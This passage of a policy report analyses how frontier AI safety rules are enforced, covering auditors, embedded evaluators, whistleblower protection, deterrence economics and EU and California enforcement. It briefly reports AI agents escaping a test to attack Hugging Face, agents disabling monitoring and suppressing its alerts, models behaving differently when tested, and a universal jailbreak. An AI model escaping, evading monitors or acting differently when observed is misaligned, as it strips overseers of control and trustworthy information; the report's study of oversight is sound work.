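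Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated, just as a second technician in Gujarat could sample the same chimney. A second laboratory could rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, and an inspector could check again that access to the weights requires approval from several people. But an auditor can only use records and memories to reconstruct whether staff took an alert seriously last June. Paying auditors for accuracy has a similar limitation, because it requires a true value to compare their reports with. Gujarat had a numerical limit on pollution, while most promises in safety frameworks have no comparable standard. Better incentives for auditors would therefore help most where the rules are already precise.

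### Private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to do much of a regulator's work. Each developer could choose whether to submit to one. The body would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Ball thinks an ordinary government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several bodies with different methods could discover what works. They would oversee the whole company, because a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date.

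Early versions of SB 813 had a similar design. The Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time, though the plaintiff could have tried to prove otherwise. An even earlier version made certification a defence against liability. The final law has neither provision, and a court may treat an audit only as relevant evidence. This removes most of the danger of the original plan, but also most of a developer's reason to take part.

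The main objection is that private regulators would compete on leniency. If developers can choose their certifier, strict certifiers will lose business to lax ones. Gujarat's auditors showed this leniency even though they couldn't offer their clients protection from lawsuits. Shipping provides similar evidence, since classification societies also compete for customers and the OECD found that their diligence varied.

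Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Early versions of SB 813 would have required rules on conflicts of interest and made certifiers withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. The Attorney General could also have declined to renew a certifier's designation. These safeguards depend on the government being able to recognise a lax certifier, which takes much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

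Insurers could help by refusing to cover developers with lax certifiers, as they refused to cover tankers without certificates. But a developer protected from lawsuits needs less insurance, and its insurer has less reason to be strict. Ball's scheme therefore weakens one of the pressures that could keep certifiers honest. It might still work with a much narrower liability shield, or if the government assigned certifiers to developers.

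### Testing by government bodies

A government laboratory doesn't need fees from developers, so it avoids the conflict of interest of an auditor who wants to be rehired. But it does need access to their models at the right time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

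Tests like this can check a company's claims about how capable or well protected a model is, but not whether staff followed the company's procedures. Some models may also behave differently when they are being tested. And a test before release reveals little about experiments like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessment mainly as a way to confirm claims about models' capabilities and safeguards. After the incidents of summer 2026, outsiders also wanted to know what happened during training and internal use.

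### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic compared the idea to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, though, an AI company can choose its inspectors and send them away.

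Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge these in public without revealing what they cover.

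METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is also creating two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR, a non-profit, takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. METR's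 arrangement is clearly better on this point, but METR still depends on companies being willing to keep giving it access.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They are narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope |
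| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If Apollo can't establish it independently, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to attest, though Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined.

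In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement breaks Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. None of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, and they may well satisfy the Accord, which is vaguer than Altman's promise.

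The criticism seems right about the pledge, though the work is valuable. Apollo's question about secret subversion, for instance, matters more for safety than many items on a compliance checklist, but answering it wouldn't show whether OpenAI keeps its promises. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to checking that, because it covers the company's practices. A public report on those practices would be the nearest thing yet to an independent compliance review of a frontier developer.

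### Employees who report

Employees don't have to negotiate for access, and they may notice problems that no agreement with an evaluator would cover, but their employer can fire them. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

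These protections are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an agent break out of its sandbox wouldn't qualify, nor would an outside contractor. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

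California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency, so "illusion" is too strong a word. But the law leaves a gap for conduct that is dangerous but legal, which could be common in frontier AI because companies write much of the standard they must meet. The narrow definition of catastrophic risk widens that gap. For example, an employee who had warned in June that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet might not have been describing a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

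Illinois also protects covered employees who report violations or serious public dangers, and requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. California's AB 1405 similarly bars an audit firm from punishing an employee who tells the state that the firm is breaking the auditing rules.

SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The omission became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. All three had been closely involved in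 METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi.

Outsiders cannot yet tell which side is right, but the dismissals could deter others whatever the reason for them. One of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. Such fear would also make the work of compliance reviewers and embedded evaluators less reliable, because they need candid interviews with employees. Legislators could add auditors and embedded evaluators to the list of protected recipients. They would have to require these recipients to keep trade secrets confidential, but most already accept such duties.

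## Penalties weighed against the gain from breaking a rule

Auditors, testers and employees raise the chance that somebody discovers a breach. Whether that chance changes a company's conduct depends on how much the company would lose if caught and how much it would gain from breaking the rule.

### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence when they expect to be better off than if they had put their time and money into something else. If an offence brings in *Y*, and the authorities impose a punishment worth *f* with probability *p*, the offender's expected utility is

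*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

The function *U* measures how much the offender values each outcome, and its shape reflects the offender's attitude to risk. For a company that values only money and is indifferent to risk, *U* can be left out of the calculation.

The economists Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, apply this to a firm that must spend *x* to comply. If its profit before that cost is *π*, it earns *π* − *x* by complying. By violating, it earns *π* − *F* when the regulator fines it and *π* when the regulator doesn't, which averages *π* − *pF*. It therefore complies when *x* is less than *pF*. A frontier developer may also profit from releasing a model sooner, so write *G* for everything it gains from the breach. The condition for compliance becomes

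*G* < *p* × *F*.

*G* includes the money the company saved on staff time, testing and computing power, but the gain from releasing earlier is probably larger. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. If a new model would add 10% to that, a nine-day delay would cost the company about $50 million in sales.

*p* is the chance of a sanction, which is lower than the chance of discovery because, after somebody notices the breach, investigators have to prove it and an authority has to decide to act. If each of these three steps succeeds half the time, *p* is 12.5%. *F* is the amount the company pays, which may be far below the legal maximum.

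Regulators can easily overlook the probability of a penalty (*p*) when they set its size (*F*). U.S. Coast Guard policy requires penalties to exceed the economic benefits of noncompliance, which is enough to deter violations only if every violation is penalized. If only one in ten is penalized, the penalty has to exceed ten times the benefit.

### What the laws allow

| Law | Penalty |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
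| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, in the state's suit against OpenAI |

A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information from the European Commission, Stan reported. Illinois has a separate charge of $1,000 a day for companies that fail to file the required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, according to the National Law Review. A large developer could ignore that duty for a year and owe $365,000.

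The sum under the Unfair Competition Law depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint names two OpenAI entities, along with 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reported to the state as one violation by each named entity, the total would be about $400,000. If it instead counted each of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the total would be $3.5 million. A total of $50 million would require 10,000 violations by each entity, which is conceivable if every customer who read a misleading safety statement counts. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation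 in a separate suit over ChatGPT, where the total would also depend on how the court counts violations.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a turnover of $20 billion and would gain $50 million from a breach. The largest possible EU fine is $600 million, so the break-even chance of being fined that amount is $50 million divided by $600 million, or about 8%. The company should comply if it expects the chance to be higher than that. Under SB 53, a single penalty of $1 million is too small to deter the company even if it is certain to pay.

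The result is sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes the example only as described.

| Assumption | Chance of a sanction at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine, gain of $50 million | 8% |
| The gain is only $10 million | 2% |
| The gain is $200 million | 33% |
| The Commission imposes a sixth of the maximum, $100 million | 50% |
| The fine arrives after three years, and the company discounts future money by 20% a year | 14% |
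| Turnover is $2 billion, so the maximum fine is $60 million | 83% |
| One SB 53 penalty of $1 million, gain of $50 million | No chance is high enough |
| One SB 53 penalty of $1 million, gain of $100,000 | 10% |

The last row roughly describes a company deciding whether to publish a document. Writing the document costs little and anyone can see if it is missing, so a $1 million penalty is more than enough to make publishing worthwhile. The same penalty gives a company almost no reason to comply with a duty that would delay a release by a week. The enforcement school predicts this pattern, which here follows from the size of the penalty alone.

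Penalties for several violations could add up. A company that stood to gain $50 million and was certain to be caught would be deterred under SB 53 if a court would find more than 50 violations, or under the Illinois schedule if it would find at least 18. But a company that skips one safety test before one release may have committed only one violation.

The EU ceiling may also be too low to deter some breaches. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so a breach that brings in more profit than that is worthwhile for the company even if it is certain to be fined. The ceiling also depends on current revenue, while the gain from being first may depend on revenue the company hopes to have in five years. A start-up with few sales would face a maximum of €15 million.

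Courts can also make a company give up its gain, a remedy called disgorgement. California is seeking disgorgement of any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. A company that loses the gain *G* and also pays the penalty *F* when caught breaks even if the probability of detection *p* equals *G* / (*F* + *G*). With a $1 million penalty and a $50 million gain, the break-even probability is 98%. When the penalty is this small relative to the gain, disgorgement deters only if detection is nearly certain, because a company that escapes detection keeps everything.

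Companies can also be fined without breaking the rule, because a regulator makes a mistake or reads a vague rule against them. Earnhart and Friesen note that their results hold only if this risk is sufficiently smaller than a violator's. Only the difference between the two risks deters violations. If violators face a 10% chance of the maximum EU fine and compliant companies face 3%, complying reduces the risk by 7 percentage points, less than the 8 points the example needs. Clearer rules would strengthen deterrence here without changing the fine.

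### Why not have a tiny risk of an enormous fine?

The condition depends only on the product of *p* and *F*, so a regulator could in principle halve its inspections and double its fines without changing anyone's conduct. This would save money, because catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to bring *p* close to zero and raise the fine high enough to produce the desired deterrence.

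The economist Cohen, in *Oil Spills*, a review of the Coast Guard evidence, objects that fines on that scale would bankrupt any firm that spilled a few pints. Few companies would then risk carrying oil at all. A frontier AI developer also can't pay more than it has, so one that expects to fail unless it releases first may regard a ruinous fine as no worse than losing the race. Very large penalties are therefore less useful when the temptation to break the rule is greatest.

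In Becker's model, raising the probability of conviction, *p*, by a given percentage also deters offenders more than raising the punishment by the same percentage if they like risk, and less if they dislike it. Judges commonly believed that the probability mattered more, and Becker inferred from this that offenders on balance like risk. Whether companies do too is an empirical question.

### Losses outside the fine

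A company whose breach becomes public may lose money even if no regulator fines it. Write *L* for these losses and *q* for the chance of exposure. The condition is then

*G* < *p* × *F* + *q* × *L*.

With the same $50 million gain and $1 million penalty, and with *p* and *q* both at 25%, the company complies if exposure would cost it more than about $200 million, or 1% of its turnover. A modest loss of business could therefore be enough to make the company comply, even though SB 53's penalty isn't.

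*q* is hard to estimate. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. That would be about a third, but many of these incidents may have broken no rule.

Having to stop work may be the most costly of these losses for a company. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market. In the United States, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a demand by a coalition of state attorneys general that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face attack until it could show that such testing was safe. The demand was not an order, but if an authority could hold back the example company's new model for 90 days, the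 company would lose almost $500 million in sales, nearly as much as the largest EU fine.

A halt also suits the offence, because a developer that skips a safety step mainly gains time. If a breach saves nine days and the authority can impose a 90-day halt, a 10% chance of the halt cancels the expected gain. The authority doesn't have to estimate what a day is worth to the developer. Detaining ships had a similar advantage over fines in the tanker regime.

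Court orders can also impose costs. California's suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the state wins, OpenAI would have to pay for safeguards it allegedly left out, but it would still have benefited from going without them until then.

A company that breaks a rule can lose customers and be excluded from government contracts, and lenders and insurers may become more cautious. Cohen lists these possibilities for polluters and reports several studies in which share prices fell after news of spills or enforcement. The evidence is mixed on whether those falls exceed the expected cost of penalties and cleanup. If they don't, adding a reputational loss to the fine would count the same money twice.

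Investors might matter more for a company about to sell shares to the public. Florida sued OpenAI weeks before the company was expected to file for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability could deter more than its dollar value suggests, since the executives who decide on a breach don't usually pay the company's fines. Researchers who dislike what they learn can move to a rival, and replacing them may be expensive, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI companies.

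These losses deter a breach only if obeying the rule would have avoided them. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly caused to children and adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those suits could cost far more than SB 53's penalties, but they give OpenAI little reason to follow its safety framework more closely. OpenAI's spokesperson complained, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that California had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. If other companies share that view, they may conclude that disclosure costs money, and disclose less.

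### Does likelihood or size matter more?

Evidence from other sectors supports deterrence in general, but it is divided on whether the likelihood or the size of a penalty deters more. For ordinary crime, Earnhart and Friesen report that field data mostly favour likelihood, whereas laboratory experiments favour size.

Their own study covers 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. They measured the solid matter in each plant's wastewater as a ratio of the amount its permit allowed, and estimated how that ratio changed with the likelihood and size of federal sanctions. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of sanctions reduced pollution, and likelihood had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, raising either seemed to increase pollution.

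Their explanation is that some managers comply because they think they should. A small threat of punishment can lead these managers to see a violation as something they can pay for, at a low price. A larger threat outweighs this effect. If frontier developers respond in the same way, a small penalty that authorities rarely impose could be worse than none. Evidence from chemical plants may not apply to AI developers, but it is a reason to doubt that a token fine is harmless.

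The average plant discharged only about a third of what its permit allowed. A company that only weighed *G* against *pF* would have no reason to stay so far below the limit, except to leave a margin for accidents. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey of research on pollution, safety and tax, similarly concludes that inspections and sanctions deter violations but can't explain all the behaviour researchers observe.

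Research on Coast Guard penalties for oil spills gives stronger evidence that the size of a penalty matters. Weber and Crew (2000), in *Deterrence theory and marine oil spills*, compared 46 port regions and found that larger and faster penalties reduced spills, while the evidence on the likelihood of a penalty was ambiguous. Imposing penalties ten days sooner was associated with 0.6% less spillage. Their abstract reports a 10% effect from selected increases in severity, but Cohen cites the same study as estimating that raising the fine for large spills from $1 to $2 a gallon would halve spillage. The two figures may describe different changes, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

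The Coast Guard's fines for spills ranged from a fraction of a cent to $73 per litre, and large spills had the lowest rates. Weber and Crew thought this undermined deterrence. A flat ceiling like SB 53's has the same defect, since a company pays at most $1 million for a violation whether it risked a small incident or an enormous one.

Cohen also concludes that fines of a few thousand dollars deter very little. But he finds that crews spilled less oil when the Coast Guard watched them transfer it. Random port patrols had a similar effect, while general compliance inspections had less. This suggests that what inspectors watch may matter as much as how often they come. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be having inspectors observe a risky training run or evaluation while it happens.

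In a study of paper mills, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine produced substantially more compliance than one more inspection, and that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. A fine also reminds other companies that the regulator is willing to act, so the result doesn't clearly show that the size of a penalty matters more than its likelihood. Either way, warning letters alone are unlikely to improve compliance much.

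Studies of corporate crime are less encouraging. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department assessment of a 2014 research review, rates legal deterrence as ineffective. Neither the ten pooled studies of punitive sanctions nor the 18 of regulatory policy showed a significant effect. These studies compared companies at a single point in time, which could hide a real effect if regulators concentrate on the worst offenders. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) analysed 58 studies and found that regulatory policy did deter companies, though inconsistently, and that combinations of measures deterred them consistently. According to *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on that analysis, more frequent inspections appear particularly important.

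There is better evidence that enforcement reduces the harm itself. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research on pollution in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and found that enforcement significantly reduced emissions as well as violations.

Whether better detection or larger penalties would do more to deter frontier AI developers probably depends on the law. The EU's maximum fine is large enough that a moderate chance of paying it should deter many breaches, so the Commission would gain most from detecting more breaches and showing that it will impose substantial fines. Under SB 53 and the Illinois law, better detection can't make up for a penalty smaller than the gain from a single breach. To deter such breaches, legislators would have to raise the maximum penalty or rely on losses other than the fine.

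They would also have to decide what triggers the penalty. *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, another study of Coast Guard enforcement, derives an ideal scheme that penalises both the amount of oil spilled and any noncompliance that inspectors find before a spill. A similar mix seems sensible for AI, where the worst harms may be too rare to serve as the only trigger, or too large for any company to pay for.

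### Making compliance cheaper

A government can also shift the balance by reducing *G*. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) both expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including testing models, compiling transparency reports, watching for incidents and notifying regulators. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do enough of the work to bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This could help start-ups in particular, because large firms bear fixed compliance costs more easily.

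The idea would matter most where paperwork is the main burden. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, €400,000 is trivial. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves distinguish administrative costs from the cost of changing a product to meet a standard. The law professor Paul Ohm thinks compliance costs will fall close to zero, while O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the burden to remain after automation.

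Suppose $10 million of the gain in the worked example comes from avoiding compliance work and $40 million from releasing earlier. Automating four-fifths of the work would lower the gain to $42 million and the break-even chance under the maximum EU fine from 8% to 7%. If automation also made the tests fast enough to remove three-quarters of the delay, the gain would fall to $12 million and the break-even chance to 2%. Faster testing therefore reduces the gain much more than cheaper compliance work does, but even with both, a $1 million penalty would be smaller than the gain.

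Marino and Lane argue that human reviewers won't be able to keep up with AI systems that change constantly. They describe a program in which an "Inspector" checks whether a system complies, and a "Mechanic" alters the system's data, models or documents until the Inspector finds no violation. They acknowledge that the Inspector could pass a system that breaks the law if the Inspector's information is incomplete, out of date or false. Verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access to it is an open problem. Repeating the loop until the system passes could also favour changes that hide a fault from the Inspector over changes that fix it.

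When a frontier developer uses AI to check compliance, that AI may need checking too. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A company that gave its compliance work to similar agents would save money, but its reports would be only as reliable as the agents.

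A rule with an automatability trigger would have no force until AI could do the compliance work, and that AI may arrive at the same time as the dangers the rule addresses, or after them. Developers would also know better than anyone else whether the tools were ready, and would have a reason to understate their readiness.

Automation could also raise the expected penalty. O'Keefe and Frazier think automated compliance works best when regulators responsibly automate their oversight. A small agency with legal access to a developer's logs might then examine all of them instead of a sample, which would raise *p*.

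## What regulators do when they suspect a breach

When a regulator first suspects a breach, it seldom knows whether the company misread the rule, made a mistake or decided to cheat. It has to act before it knows whether it should help a confused company or punish a cheating one.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommend that the regulator start with persuasion and get tougher only if the company doesn't put things right. In their best-known example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. They drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the base and hardly any should reach the tip. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

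This is a version of tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating. A regulator that forgives everything invites cheating, but one that punishes every slip gives willing companies no reward for cooperating, and they may start contesting every point and disclosing only what the law requires.

The threat of the harshest penalty matters even if the regulator never carries it out. Suppose repairing a fault would cost a company $5 million, and ignoring a warning letter brings a 90% chance of a $1 million penalty. If the regulator can do nothing more, ignoring the letter costs $900,000 on average, so the company ignores it.

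Now suppose that a company that still refuses after the penalty has a 50% chance of losing a licence worth $100 million. Refusing would then mean an expected loss of $50 million to save $5 million, so the company would give in. A company that ignores the letter therefore has a 90% chance of paying for both the penalty and the repair, which comes to $5.4 million on average. Repairing the fault as soon as the letter arrives costs only $5 million.

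The result depends on the regulator actually escalating to harsher penalties. If the chance of a penalty were 60%, waiting would cost only $3.6 million on average, so the company would delay the repair. Because the regulator can remove its licence, the company can't avoid the repair forever, but the lower penalties still have to make delay unprofitable.

A drastic power also works badly on its own. If a regulator can only write letters or close a company down, a company accused of a moderate breach knows it won't be closed down. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have several sanctions of increasing severity.

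Research on Australian nursing homes gives the idea some support. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found in 1994 that compliance improved after visits by inspectors who expressed clear disapproval but treated managers with respect. It fell after visits by inspectors who either humiliated managers or were merely tolerant. Nursing homes are numerous and easy to visit, though, and an inspector can see most of what goes on in them.

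The pyramid also assumes that the regulator and the developer will deal with each other repeatedly and that there is time to escalate. Neither assumption is safe if a training run is already dangerous. Braithwaite says regulators should normally start at the bottom of the pyramid but can start higher when the danger is serious. A regulator can use that exception only if it learns of the danger in time.

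American regulators lack most of the steps in the enforcement pyramid. Frontier developers don't need a licence to train a model, so regulators can't revoke one. California's SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a developer breaches its safety duties. The EU's AI Act comes much closer to a full pyramid.

### Help first, under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, relies mostly on milder steps. A committee of ten governments examines suspected breaches. Another government or the treaty's secretariat can bring a case, and so can a country that concludes it can't comply despite its best efforts. The committee looks for an "amicable solution", typically a plan with dates and limits. All the parties then decide what to do at a meeting, where they can offer technical and financial help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such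 as its right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

An early test of the procedure came in May 1995, when Russia and several other countries in the region warned that they might not be able to phase out the chemicals by the deadline, which for most of them was 1 January 1996. The committee treated the warning as a report under the procedure. In December the parties asked Russia for more data and a detailed plan, supported international funding, and limited its exports of the chemicals mainly to former Soviet republics. They adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

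The committee gained influence when the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, made its support for Russia's phase-out depend on the committee being satisfied. Donor countries later paid, through the World Bank, for Russia to close its factories. Russia stopped producing the main ozone-depleting chemicals in December 2000, almost five years late, and the parties then recorded its return to compliance.

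Chayes and Chayes could claim this as a success for their managerial approach, because Russia admitted the problem and got a plan instead of a punishment. Downs and colleagues could point to the export restrictions and the threat of losing the money. The plan also didn't stop Russian chemicals from reaching the black market in the meantime.

A frontier developer may need an agreed interpretation of a vague duty or time to build a secure test environment, but it doesn't need money from a fund. A plan with deadlines could provide the interpretation or the time, and outsiders can check progress against deadlines far more easily than a promise to improve.

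### The EU's steps

The AI Act gives the European Commission four formal powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the documents a provider must keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance | It must state the purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | The documents aren't enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
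| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a penalty up to the Act's ceiling | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the provider has had a chance to respond to preliminary findings |

Before using any of the first three powers, the Commission's AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If, during talks over measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Such commitments resemble the plans under the Montreal Protocol, except that a provider can be fined for breaking them.

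The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing access to a model, even if it never proves that the company broke a safety duty. Companies therefore have more reason to answer its first letter.

Market withdrawal replaces loss of a licence as the most severe sanction. The Commission would probably hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses rely on, and companies know this. It is easier to imagine the Commission restricting a model, making commitments binding or imposing a moderate fine, so these middle steps may do more to make its requests credible.

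In late August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, the Commission started with its mildest measure, sending requests for information to AI companies. More than 30 firms had reportedly not published the training data summary that the Act requires.

Some of those firms may not have broken the law yet, because providers have until August 2027 to make models they were already selling before August 2025 comply. For newer models, the gap conflicts with the enforcement school's expectation that companies will comply with duties to publish documents. One explanation is that nobody could fine them until August 2026. Another is that a summary of training data may help copyright owners who want to sue, so publishing it can cost a company much more than writing it. A request for information takes the Commission little effort and will show which firms had merely put off publishing.

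In November the Commission followed up with questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. As far as public reports show, it has not yet moved on to evaluations, measures or fines. A regulator that starts with mild steps and escalates only when needed should be at this stage after four months, but so would a regulator that had no intention of going further.

The Act may not cover a model that escapes during testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. This exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a laboratory hardly fits that definition.

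The argument for coverage starts from Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. One plausible way to reconcile these texts is to read the duties as covering a model's earlier development once the provider sells it.

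For the attack on Hugging Face, much would then depend on whether OpenAI's unreleased prototype counted as a version of a model already on sale. The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI was already selling a version of it. It can't make that argument against a company that tests a wholly new model and never releases it.

### California's path from talks to a lawsuit

California negotiated with OpenAI before suing it. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the company's restructuring plans for a year and a half and secured concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The state could bargain for promises without going to court because OpenAI wanted to restructure, but a year later the state had less to bargain with.

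In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving its models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said he wanted to determine whether OpenAI should be held legally accountable. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* pointed out that the subpoena didn't mean investigators had found a violation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

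California Attorney General Bonta sued 47 days later, on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court. In the complaint, he described OpenAI's answers as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and accused the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state also accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

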